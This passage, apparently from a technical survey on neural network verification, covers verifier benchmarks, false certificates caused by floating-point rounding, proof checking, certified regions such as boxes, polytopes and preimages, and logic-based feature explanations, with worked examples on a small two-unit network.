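One of their constructions uses pairs of units that cannot both be off. For an input x between −1 and 1, let one unit receive x + 0.1 and the other −x + 0.1. The two values add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. If the nominal label's score is the larger of the two outputs and every rival scores 0, the label never changes. But both units are unstable, and a relaxation that treats them separately allows both outputs to be 0. The full construction uses up to 128 such pairs and takes the smallest of their scores.

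Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, with a limit of ten minutes each. They used a server with 32 processor cores and no GPU, so the ranking may differ from the competition's. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved. A zero often means the verifier does not support the network's operations.

| Why the label cannot change | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
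|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired units cannot both be off | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Ball is smaller than the exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Smallest margin is at a corner | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Paired channels differ only in their constants | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| First layers map the ball to one point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Every layer shrinks perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
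| One key dominates linear attention | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax attention changes little | 17 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Polynomial boundary lies outside the ball | 22 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved the most instances overall, 193, but NeuralSAT and nnenum did better on balls close to the exact radius. PyRAT was the only verifier to prove all 14 instances with paired units, and it took 21 seconds on average.

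The robust label is less certain for the polynomial networks than for the others. Troxell and colleagues search the ball for boundary points from 50 random starts and keep the instance if they find none, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. The labels based on exact radii also depend on the precision of the mixed-integer solver, which matters most for balls with 0.9999 times the exact radius.

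### False answers in both directions

All 225 instances have the label "robust", but Marabou reported five of them as not robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers made this mistake when the ball's radius was 0.999 times the exact one. The nearest adversarial example is then just outside the ball, and a small numerical error can make it appear inside.

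A programming bug caused the opposite mistake in one popular verifier, which Troxell and colleagues leave unnamed. A network is not robust if any rival label can win somewhere in the ball. The verifier checked the rivals in turn but returned only the result for the last one, so it reported "robust" if the first rival could win but the last could not. The researchers found the bug by testing balls slightly larger than the exact radius, and the developers have since fixed it. It appeared only when a particular preliminary step was switched on, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it.

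### Measuring what makes an instance hard

We can't tell from a timeout alone what made the instance difficult. Troxell and colleagues therefore estimate five quantities by sampling inputs from the ball and computing interval bounds. The table lists their values for the two-unit network at radius 0.7, assuming uniform sampling.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest margin among the samples | about 0.1 |
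| Gap between this margin and the interval bound, divided by the margin | (0.1 + 1.3)/0.1 = 14 |
| Share of unstable units | 1 |
| Logarithm of the number of distinct gradients, after rounding | ln 4 ≈ 1.4 |
| Average number of inputs that effectively influence the margin | 1.25 |

The last measure is the square of the gradient's ℓ1 norm divided by the square of its ℓ2 norm. It equals 1 if only one input matters and n if n inputs matter equally.

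In an older benchmark of MNIST networks, the relative gap was at least 200,000 for the last 16 instances, far higher than for the others, which suggests that loose interval bounds are the main obstacle. In another older benchmark, of convolutional networks, seven instances had more than 1,000 effective inputs each, and at most two verifiers could prove any one of them. The measures also interact, since the share of unstable units had little effect on timeouts when only a few inputs mattered.

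These are correlations, and Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the five measures fully explain running time. Developers can still use the measures to choose test cases. For example, a tighter relaxation should help most on the corner instances, which have simple gradients but large relative gaps.

### When rounding changes the network itself

A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong about a deployed network even if the verifier has no bugs. Most networks use float32 numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Neighbouring float32 numbers near 20 million are 2 apart.

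Suppose the two-unit network adds 20,000,000 to a₁ + a₂ in one layer and subtracts it again in the next to get the rival score. In exact arithmetic, the robustness radius is still 0.75. In float32, a sum above 1 comes out as 2, and a sum of at most 1 comes out as 0. At (0.6, 0) the exact rival score is 1.2, but the computed score is 2, which beats the nominal label's 1.5. The radius of the float32 network is only 0.5.

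An exact verifier can certify a radius of 0.7 for this network, while an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.6. This doesn't violate weak duality, because rounding makes the two results apply to different functions. If the competition's reference run rounded the same way as the attack, the attack would count as correct and the verifier would lose 150 points.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2020, when Jia and Rinard published *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. The early examples involved complete verifiers, which leave no gap between the certified and the true radius. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the radius, and the gap might be large enough to exceed the rounding error.

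Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that exact arithmetic in the certifier is not always enough, because the network itself runs in floating point. The tests used an existing ℓ2 certifier that computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. For each of three float32 networks, Murray stopped after finding 30 false certificates, with radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With float16, which keeps only about three significant digits, false certificates appeared at radii of up to about 0.009.

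Murray then looked for false certificates that would matter in practice, using unaltered test images, ordinary radii and perturbed images with standard 8-bit brightness levels. The search found none for the three networks as trained.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to add a large constant to every unit of the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer, as in the example above. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray showed that 24 of these certificates were false by finding an image within that radius that gets a different label. After the same change, Murray found 204 false certificates for a network trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of its certified images. All three counts are lower bounds, because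 the search can miss counterexamples.

For ordinary networks, rounding is mainly a risk for inputs very close to the boundary. It is a much bigger problem if the person who supplies the network wants the certificate to be wrong.

### Certificates that include the rounding error

A network computed in floating point has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's constant L and bounds the rounding error separately. The certificate requires, for each rival,

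m̂(x₀) − Lε − E₀ − E_ε > 0,

where m̂(x₀) is the computed margin at the nominal input, E₀ bounds its rounding error, and E_ε bounds the rounding error of the margin anywhere in the ball.

The condition follows from three bounds. The exact margin at x₀ is at least m̂(x₀) − E₀. Moving to another input in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most Lε. The floating-point margin there is at most E_ε below the exact margin.

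The method computes error bounds layer by layer, starting from the input. If D is the error bound for one layer's outputs, the bound for the next layer is αD + β. Here α is slightly larger than the most that next layer's weights can stretch a vector, and β covers the layer's own rounding error. β grows with the size of the numbers in the calculation, so large constants make it large even if they cancel. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can exceed the largest one the format can store.

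In the example with 20,000,000, E₀ and E_ε are both greater than 1, so their sum exceeds the margin of 1.5 and the method certifies nothing. This is safe but pessimistic, since the float32 network keeps its label up to a radius of 0.5.

The bounds are much more practical for ordinary networks. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. Accounting for rounding reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Murray recovered most of that loss by also running the network in float64, which keeps about 16 digits, and measuring the actual rounding error instead of relying only on the worst case. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, lost most of its float32 certificates on most of the networks.

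### Proofs that a small program can check

The competition requires a counterexample from any tool that reports "not robust", but accepts "robust" without a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope to require proofs eventually. They cite growing research on such proofs, including *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) by Isac and colleagues.

As earlier sections explained, a branch-and-bound proof consists of one list of multipliers for each final case. The three lists for the two-unit network at radius 0.7 are short enough to write out:

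| Case | Inequalities to add | Rival score at most |
|---|---|---|
| First unit off | a₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.7, plus ½ × (x₁ ≤ 0.7), plus ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 0.7) | 1.4 |
| First on, second off | (x₁ ≤ 0.7), plus (x₂ ≤ 0.7) | 1.4 |
| Both on | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 0.7) | 1.4 |

In every case, the nominal label's score of 1.5 is higher. A checker has to confirm that the inequalities hold in their cases, add them up, and verify that no case is missing. If it also required a proof for every rival label, it would catch the bug that Troxell and colleagues found.

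Proofs for larger networks can be very long. β-CROWN averaged 208,000 branches on one CIFAR-10 network, and a complete proof with that many branches could contain over 100,000 lists of multipliers.

Checking a proof in exact arithmetic does not solve the rounding problem either if the proof describes the network without rounding. The certifier Murray tested was formally proved correct and used exact arithmetic, but it still issued false certificates for the float32 networks. Murray's own theorem covers floating-point execution, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked it, assuming some standard properties of matrix norms. But the program that issues the certificates is separate Python code without a formal proof, so a programming error could still make a certificate false.

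## Boxes, polytopes and volumes instead of balls

Even a perfect verifier leaves part of the robust region uncovered if we only use it to check balls around the nominal input. In the two-unit example, the robust region has an area of 3.4375 in a domain of area 4. The largest robust ball, of radius 0.75, covers 65% of the robust region. We can cover the other 35% with a different shape, but not with a tighter relaxation or a longer search.

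| Certified set | Area | Share of the robust region |
|---|---|---|
| Square of half-width 0.375 (interval propagation) | 0.5625 | 16% |
| Square of half-width 0.5 (triangles) | 1 | 29% |
| Square of half-width 0.75 (exact) | 2.25 | 65% |
| Box with x₁ from −1 to 0.5 and x₂ from −1 to 1 | 3 | 87% |

The last box is the largest one that fits. It touches the decision boundary at two corners, so a certificate can cover it only up to the box's boundary. The box that PARADE proves adversarial gives an upper bound of 3.5 on the area of the robust region.

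The largest box proves a smaller radius than the square of half-width 0.75, because its right side is only 0.5 from the centre.

### A separate width for every feature

In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) keep the box centred on the nominal input but give each coordinate its own half-width εⱼ. They find the box with the largest volume by maximising the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths while keeping a certified lower bound on the margin positive. The bound comes from parallel lines like Wong and Kolter's, combined with intervals wherever those are tighter.

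Binary search works for a single radius but not for hundreds of widths, so the method follows the gradient of the bound with respect to all the widths at once. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation, to keep the search close to the constraint. If the final box still violates the constraint, the method shrinks all the widths by 1% at a time until the bound holds.

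For the two-unit network, the upper lines of the two ReLUs add up to x₁ + ε₁ + ε₂, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε₁ − ε₂. The product ε₁ε₂ is largest when both features use equal shares of the margin, which gives ε₁ = 0.375 and ε₂ = 0.75. The resulting box has area 1.125, compared with 1 for the best square under the same bound. For a linear classifier with n inputs and weights wⱼ, the same reasoning gives εⱼ = m(x₀)/(n|wⱼ|), so the best box has the same proportions around every input.

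The improvement in the example occurs only because the relaxation is more sensitive to x₁ than to x₂. With exact bounds, the largest centred box is the square of half-width 0.75. However, the improvement lowers the certified max-norm radius, which is the smallest half-width, from 0.5 to 0.375.

Liu and colleagues report the geometric mean of the half-widths to compare it with a single radius. The table shows averages over test images, with pixel values between −1 and 1. SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

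| Network | Training | Single radius | Mean half-width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 300 | Normal | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 300 | On PGD examples | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | Normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | On PGD examples | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 3 layers of 1,024 | Normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
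| SVHN, 3 layers of 1,024 | On PGD examples | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

A ratio of 1.13 looks modest, but over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it multiplies the volume by more than 10⁴².

The ratios are larger after adversarial training, apparently because those networks ignore many pixels. On one MNIST image, some half-widths reached 0.4, although training had used perturbations of at most 0.1. For a network trained this way to tell 1s from 7s, the box was narrow at the pixels where a 7 has its horizontal stroke. The proportions hardly changed from image to image, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the lists of widths (0.977 after normal training). Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using them as a general measure of how robust each feature is. However, the widths depend on the relaxation as well as on the network, as the small example shows.

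Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, search for regions without needing a differentiable bound. In their system, MaRVeL, a numerical optimiser generates candidate regions and a verifier checks each one. The verifier returns the inputs closest to the decision boundary, which the optimiser uses to choose the next candidate. The regions can then be as large as an accurate verifier can certify.

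### Regions that follow the network or the data

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes regions by the state of the hidden units rather than by a box. It requires some units to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. Freeing more units makes the region larger. A specification is minimal if it guarantees the label but would stop doing so if any other unit were freed. Finding one can take many calls to a verifier, so the paper also studies how to find a starting point with less computation.

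Adversarial examples can help here, because a valid specification must exclude them. In the two-unit network, both units are off at the input (−0.4, 0). At the adversarial input (0.9, −0.95), only the second unit is on, so the specification must require the second unit to be off. The mirror image of this input shows that the specification must also require the first unit to be off. The resulting region is the left-hand quarter of the domain, with an area of 1.

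Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, get their regions from the training data. They design a classifier for data in which each class lies close to a low-dimensional linear subspace. To classify x, they multiply it by a constant λ and find the point d nearest to λx that satisfies |sᵢ·d| ≤ 1 for every training point sᵢ. The training points for which |sᵢ·d| = 1 then vote on the label.

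Suppose there are only two training points, (1, 0) with label A and (0, 1) with label B, and λ = 2. The allowed points d form a square with sides at ±1. The input (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1.8, 0.4), and the nearest allowed point is (1, 0.4), where only the constraint from (1, 0) is tight, so the label is A. The same constraint is the only tight one for every input with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and |x₂| < 0.5, so the certified region is a strip that extends to the right without limit. A max-norm ball around the same input stays inside this strip only if its radius is at most 0.3.

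In general, the region is a polyhedron whose faces depend on the selected training points. Pal and colleagues compared it with the ℓ2 balls from randomised smoothing, which certifies a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Neither the polyhedron nor the ball contains the other in general. On MNIST images scaled to ℓ2 length 1, they attacked a smoothed classifier using only perturbations inside their polyhedra. Its accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a perturbation size of about 0.4, while their classifier provably keeps its label on the same inputs. Some other work on smoothed classifiers certifies ellipsoids.

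The two certificates apply to different classifiers, so they cannot be fairly compared as if they were proofs about one network. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that real data may not have the subspace structure, and that their method needs clean training points that lie exactly on the subspaces.

### Covering the whole region with polytopes

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The robust region is the preimage of the outputs where the nominal label has the highest score. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) bounds this region from inside with a union of polytopes that don't overlap. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to outer bounds.

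The inner bound starts with a single polytope and grows as follows:

1. Bound the margin against each rival from below by a linear function of the input, and take the polytope where all these functions are positive.
2. Sample inputs to estimate how much of the robust region the polytope misses.
3. Split the domain in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or according to whether one ReLU is on or off, and compute a new polytope for each part.
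4. Choose the part where the polytope misses the most volume, and return to step 3 with that part.

Upper bounds on the margin give an outer bound in the same way. PREMAP's steps resemble a verifier's branch and bound, but they are designed to increase the volume of the polytopes rather than to raise the lowest bound in the ball. PREMAP therefore adjusts the slopes α and the split multipliers β so that the polytopes contain more of the sampled inputs.

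For the two-unit network, the first linear bound on the whole domain is m(x) ≥ −0.5 − x₁. It certifies the strip x₁ < −0.5, which doesn't include the nominal input. The next table shows the effect of different splits.

| Split | Certified area | Share of the robust region | Largest centred square inside (half-width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29% | None |
| At x₂ = 0 | 2 | 58% | 0.125 |
| At x₁ = 0 | 2.25 | 65% | 0.125 |
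| First unit on or off | 2.5 | 73% | 0.25 |
| Both units on or off | 3.4375 | 100% | 0.75 |

Both inputs have the same range, so the common rule of splitting the longest side doesn't determine which one to split. PREMAP tries splitting each input and compares the results. It uses a smooth score that also gives credit for samples close to a polytope, because counting only the samples inside would give no guidance when the new polytopes are still empty. On three control tasks, this score halved the average time for inner bounds. For ReLU splits, PREMAP chooses the unit that divides the volume most evenly.

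Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small networks that choose actions for vehicles and other systems, and on an MNIST classifier with 100 units in each hidden layer. The coverage ratio is the volume of the bound divided by the volume of the true set, so it is at most 1 for an inner bound and at least 1 for an outer one. The search stops when the ratio reaches a preset target. In the table, the targets are 0.90 and 1.10 for the first two tasks and 0.75 and 1.25 for the rest.

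| Task | Inputs | Inner bound: ratio, polytopes, time | Outer bound: ratio, polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 0.945, 4, 1.1 s | 1.081, 4, 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 4 (one fixed) | 0.908, 15, 10.8 s | 1.041, 1, 1.0 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 0.755, 66, 30.6 s | 1.246, 22, 11.5 s |
| Moon landing | 8 | 0.751, 97, 76.2 s | 1.249, 90, 72.3 s |
| Flying in formation | 8 | 0.750, 677, 590 s | 1.244, 43, 41.5 s |
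| MNIST, max-norm ball of radius 0.07 | 784 | 0.756, 40, 29.0 s | – |
| MNIST, max-norm ball of radius 0.09 | 784 | 0.751, 563, 366 s | – |

An exact method took 3,175 seconds on the parking task and 6,363 on the aircraft task. It could not handle the larger control networks.

The MNIST results concern the robust part of a ball. They rely on ReLU splits because trying all 784 inputs at every step would take too much memory. They also depend on the multipliers, without which the inner bound for radius 0.09 covered only 16.5% after 507 seconds. Coverage was harder still when a patch of pixels could take arbitrary values. For an 8 by 7 patch in one corner, 954 polytopes covered only 21%.

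The polytopes provably lie inside or outside the true boundary, but the ratios are estimates from random samples.

### Half-spaces around the adversarial inputs

We can also enclose the adversarial region and certify everything outside the enclosure. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, do this with half-spaces. Their method, INVPROP, takes a direction c and finds a lower bound on c·x over all inputs that produce the specified outputs. For adversarial inputs, with ties counted as adversarial, the condition on the output is m(x) ≤ 0. (With several rivals, each has its own condition and its own enclosure.) Giving the condition a multiplier γ ≥ 0 yields

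min { c·x : m(x) ≤ 0 } ≥ min over the domain of [c·x + γ·m(x)].

The inequality holds because γ·m(x) is never positive for an adversarial input. The right-hand side minimises over the domain with no condition on the output, so a backward pass can bound it. Setting γ to 0 recovers ordinary bound propagation.

In the example, let c·x be x₁. Since m(x) ≥ −0.5 − x₁ on the whole domain, choosing γ = 1 makes the sum at least −0.5, so every adversarial input has x₁ ≥ −0.5. This raises the lower bound on each ReLU input from −2 for the whole domain to −1.5 for adversarial inputs. The triangles then shrink, and the next round gives x₁ ≥ −0.19. Further rounds give 0.01 and 0.13, and the bound approaches 1/3. In the limit, everything to the left of x₁ = 1/3 is certified, which is 78% of the robust region.

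A condition on a deep network's output can tighten the limits in every layer, including those that feed later layers, so INVPROP goes through the network repeatedly. For a two-input control problem traced back over ten time steps, these repeated passes reduced the enclosed volume by four orders of magnitude.

The example also shows the two reasons why some looseness remains. The first is the relaxation, which accounts for the difference between 1/3 and 0.5, the smallest value of x₁ in the adversarial region. The second is that even exact half-spaces can't enclose the adversarial region more tightly than its convex hull, which is the strip x₁ ≥ 0.5. The strip has an area of 1, compared with 0.5625 for the adversarial region, and the area left certified is the 87% box from the first table.

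Dividing the domain reduces both kinds of looseness. Kotha and colleagues tried this on a classifier with two-dimensional inputs, enclosing the inputs it treats as familiar. Using 40 half-spaces, an exact solver reached a coverage ratio of 1.47 in 1,562 seconds. INVPROP reached 4.39 in under 4 seconds without dividing the domain, and 1.14 in 12 seconds after dividing it into four. The exact solver's bound was looser than the divided INVPROP bound because it had to use a single convex set.

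On the control problem with two inputs, INVPROP reached a ratio of 1.46 in 18 seconds, while an earlier method needed 43 seconds for a ratio of 4,021. For a drone with six inputs, it enclosed the dangerous positions in a box of volume 0.0000249, compared with 0.064 for the earlier method, and took a third of the time. (The paper describes this as 257 times smaller, but the two volumes imply a factor of about 2,570.)

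On the parking task, INVPROP's outer bounds were slightly tighter than PREMAP's and took less time to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on larger controllers, PREMAP usually did better. In the formation-flying task, PREMAP's inner bound covered 76.5% in 13 seconds, while INVPROP covered 44.1% in 361 seconds.

INVPROP has also run on a network with 8,112 inputs and about 167,000 units, but only to verify robustness. If a ball contains no adversarial inputs, conditioning on m(x) ≤ 0 leaves an empty set, and the tighter limits can help prove that it is empty. Of 116 instances that were not immediately easy, α,β-CROWN verified 48 without the condition and 54 with it. This experiment did not measure how much of a region the method can cover. For inputs with many dimensions, Kotha and colleagues recommend enclosing the set in a box, because more complicated shapes need too many half-spaces.

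### Measuring the volume

Sometimes we only want to know what share of a domain is adversarial. Even that is #P-hard to compute exactly, a result that *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* credits to a 2023 paper by Marzari and colleagues.

Wurm's network, which counts the satisfied clauses of a logical formula, suggests why. Suppose we add a first layer that rounds almost every input between 0 and 1 to whichever is nearer. With n variables, each assignment then corresponds to nearly 1/2ⁿ of the domain, and the rival wins on that part if the assignment satisfies the formula. The adversarial share is therefore almost exactly the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. We could work out that number from the exact volume, whereas finding an adversarial input would show only that it isn't zero.

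An inner bound made of polytopes that don't overlap gives a lower bound on the robust share, because their volumes can be added without counting any region twice. Zhang and colleagues used this to check whether the aircraft network gives the correct advice on at least 90% of a set of situations. Their polytopes covered 90.8% of the set after 5.6 seconds. Such a percentage is a strict guarantee only if the volumes are exact, and finding the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation.

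Sampling is a much simpler way to bound the adversarial share. If N independent uniform samples all keep the nominal label, the share is at most ln(1/δ)/N with confidence 1 − δ. For 10,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, the bound is 0.07%, regardless of the network or its input dimension.

The resulting number doesn't locate the adversarial inputs, but probabilistic enumeration tries to. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training* labels random samples as safe or unsafe and trains many decision trees on them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and the method keeps the boxes that the trees consistently classify as unsafe. With a stated confidence, these boxes cover at least a chosen fraction of the unsafe volume.

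The paper uses these boxes to train safety certificates for controllers, in place of the isolated counterexamples that PGD finds. Some of the boxes also contain safe states, but this matters little because the method checks each state before training on it, and a mixed-integer solver verifies the finished certificate. On a robot arm with six state variables, the certified region grew from 49% to 70% of the truly safe states, and the total time fell from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. Uniform random sampling produced no verified certificate for the arm. For the pole on a cart, the time also fell but the certified region did not grow, which the researchers attribute to curved boundaries that boxes approximate poorly.

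### Volume and the nearest adversarial example

A volume bound alone does not limit the distance to an adversarial example. In the two-unit network, splitting the domain at x₁ = 0 certifies the same area as the exact ball but proves a radius of only 0.125 instead of 0.75. Sampling has the same weakness. In the ball of radius 0.7501, about 0.007% of inputs are adversarial, so 10,000 uniform samples miss all of them about half the time.

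For a max-norm ball of radius 0.04 around an MNIST image, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP took 3 seconds to produce two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the ball. Because this coverage was estimated by sampling, it is strong evidence that adversarial inputs are rare in the ball, but it doesn't prove that there are none. A proof would have to show that each linear bound stays positive throughout its part of the ball, which takes one linear program per bound.

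The problem is worse in high dimensions. In 784 dimensions, halving the radius of a max-norm ball leaves only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its volume, or about 10⁻²³⁶. Every input in the smaller ball could be adversarial without noticeably changing a coverage ratio.

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional region is also close to its boundary. In a cube with 784 dimensions and sides of length 1, only about one point in eight million is more than 0.01 from every face. Suppose a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the data, even under ℓ2 perturbations of size up to ε. Pal and colleagues use this concentration of volume near the boundary to prove that, for at least one class, all but a fraction δ of the data lies in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region with the class's label, where n is the input dimension. The robustness of a typical point in the region can therefore be very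 different from that of a typical image.

A Lipschitz constant does connect volume with distance. If the margin has Lipschitz constant L and some input has a margin of −s, every input within s/L of it is also adversarial. A small enough upper bound on the adversarial volume would therefore rule out inputs with a margin of −s or lower. But with 784 inputs, a max-norm ball of radius s/L = 0.01 has a volume of about 10⁻¹³³², which is far too small for sampling to detect.

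## Sets of features that fix the label and sets that can change it

A certified region can also show which features a label depends on. A feature is one coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. Suppose a classifier keeps its label whenever a few features have their nominal values, whatever values the others take. All inputs that agree with the nominal input on those few features then form a certified region. This region may have no volume, because the chosen features are fixed, but the others can take any value.

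A set of features is a fixing set if keeping their current values guarantees the label, whatever values the other features take. It is a changing set if some change to those features alone gives a different label. A set of either kind is minimal if it is no longer of that kind once any one feature is removed, though a different set of the same kind may have fewer features. A minimal fixing set is an abductive explanation, and a minimal changing set is a contrastive explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes them as answers to "Why?" and "Why not?" respectively.

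For example, suppose a classifier has three binary features and the rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", and the nominal input is (1, 1, 1). Holding x₁ and either x₂ or x₃ at 1 guarantees the label. Holding only x₂ and x₃ does not, because x₁ can still become 0. The minimal fixing sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The label changes if x₁ alone changes or if x₂ and x₃ both change, so the minimal changing sets are {1} and {2, 3}.

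In this example, each fixing set shares a feature with each changing set. A set that shares an element with every set in a list is a hitting set of that list. The minimal hitting sets of {1} and {2, 3} are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the minimal hitting sets of {1, 2} and {1, 3} are {1} and {2, 3}.

### Why each list determines the other

This holds for every classifier with finitely many features. The proof uses the fact that F is a fixing set if and only if the features outside F do not form a changing set. Both conditions mean that no input with another label agrees with the nominal input on F.

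Every fixing set F shares at least one feature with every changing set C. Suppose they had no feature in common. Some change to the features in C alone alters the label. But this change leaves every feature in F at its nominal value, so the label cannot change, which is a contradiction.

Now suppose that a set H hits every minimal changing set. Then the features outside H contain no minimal changing set, and so no changing set at all. By the observation, H is a fixing set. The fixing sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the minimal changing sets, and the minimal fixing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The same argument works with fixing and changing sets swapped.

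Unlike Lagrangian duality, this duality leaves no gap, because no step approximates the classifier. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived the result from an older duality about contradictory sets of constraints, which goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems. Marques-Silva notes that, as a consequence, a feature belongs to some minimal fixing set if and only if it belongs to some minimal changing set.

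### Explanations inside a perturbation ball

A fixing set can be uninformative if the other features may take any value. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a classifier on three real-valued features where the label is certain only if we fix all three. If we consider only inputs within ℓ1 distance 1 of the nominal input, fixing the first feature is enough. They therefore define distance-restricted explanations, which consider only inputs in a perturbation ball. The proof above still works if we restrict it to inputs in the ball.

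The two-unit network from earlier sections shows how the sets depend on the radius. Its robust region is where x₁ < 0.75 and x₁ + |x₂| < 1.5. The nominal input is (0.4, 0.9), and ties count as losing the label.

| Max-norm radius | Minimal changing sets | Minimal fixing sets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | None | The empty set |
| From 0.1 to just below 0.2 | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
| 0.2 or more | {1} | {1} |

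A changing set first appears at radius 0.1, the robustness radius of this input. At that radius both features have to change, but at 0.2 changing x₁ alone is enough, so {1, 2} is no longer minimal.

The first row is the case with no adversarial example. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) points out that there is then no changing set, and that the only minimal fixing set is the empty set, because the label holds without fixing any features. The duality still applies, since the empty set trivially hits every changing set when there are none.

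*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) relates changing sets to adversarial examples under the ℓ0 distance, which counts how many features differ. The size of the smallest changing set is the robustness radius in this distance, provided the inputs are not restricted to a ball. If they are, it is the smallest number of features an attacker must alter to change the label while staying in the ball.

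### A verifier as the oracle

Any verifier that can hold some inputs constant can find a minimal fixing set. Huang and Marques-Silva use this procedure:

1. Hold every feature at its nominal value.
2. Release one feature, and ask the verifier whether the label can now change within the ball.
3. If it can, hold the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

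With n features, this takes n calls. For the rule "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)", testing the features in order gives {1, 3}, while testing x₃ before x₂ gives {1, 2}.

If the verifier times out, the procedure holds the feature fixed again. The result is still a fixing set if the verifier is sound, but it may not be minimal. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, argue that this hides useful information on large networks, where timeouts are common. Their method sorts features into those it proves irrelevant, those with a counterexample, and unknowns. It leaves the unknown features free in later calls, which enlarges the search region and makes counterexamples easier to find. On a network with nine inputs, the standard procedure kept features 6, 7 and 9 but found a counterexample only for 6. The new method found counterexamples for 6, 8 and 9 and left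 only 7 unknown.

We can't speed up the procedure by testing each feature separately and releasing all those that pass, because features that are safe to release alone may not be safe to release together. In the rule, for example, we can safely release either x₂ or x₃, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this with CROWN's linear lower bound on the margin. It calculates the most that releasing each feature can lower the bound, and can release a whole group at once if these decreases add up to no more than the bound's value at the nominal input. With one rival label, it is optimal to release the features with the smallest decreases first. Choosing the group is NP-hard when there are several rivals, so *FAME* then uses a greedy rule.

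For the two-unit network at the centre, CROWN's bound is m(x) ≥ 1.5 − 2ε − x₁. At radius 0.7, the budget is 0.1. Releasing x₂ uses none of it, but releasing x₁ would use 0.7, so the method returns {1}. This fixing set is valid but not minimal, because the whole ball is robust and the empty set is enough. Although the duality is exact, using a relaxed verifier reintroduces the gap.

At radius 0.8 the budget is −0.1, so the method cannot release any feature, even x₂. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this by computing the bound only for inputs where at most m features change. With m = 1, the bound becomes 0.7 − x₁ and the method can release x₂, leaving {1}, which is minimal. They then repeat the calculation around the features already released, which often tightens the bounds enough to release more.

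### Bounds from partial lists

Even if we know only some of the sets, the duality lets us bound the size of the smallest fixing set. Every fixing set must hit all the changing sets found so far, so the size of their smallest hitting set is a lower bound. The size of any fixing set we have found is an upper bound. Certificates and attacks bound the robustness radius from below and above in the same way.

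Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, compute both bounds in parallel. For the lower bound, they first look for single features that can change the label, then for pairs of other features that can. A fixing set must contain each of those single features and at least one feature from each pair. In the three-feature rule, the single feature {1} and the pair {2, 3} give a lower bound of 2, which is the size of both fixing sets.

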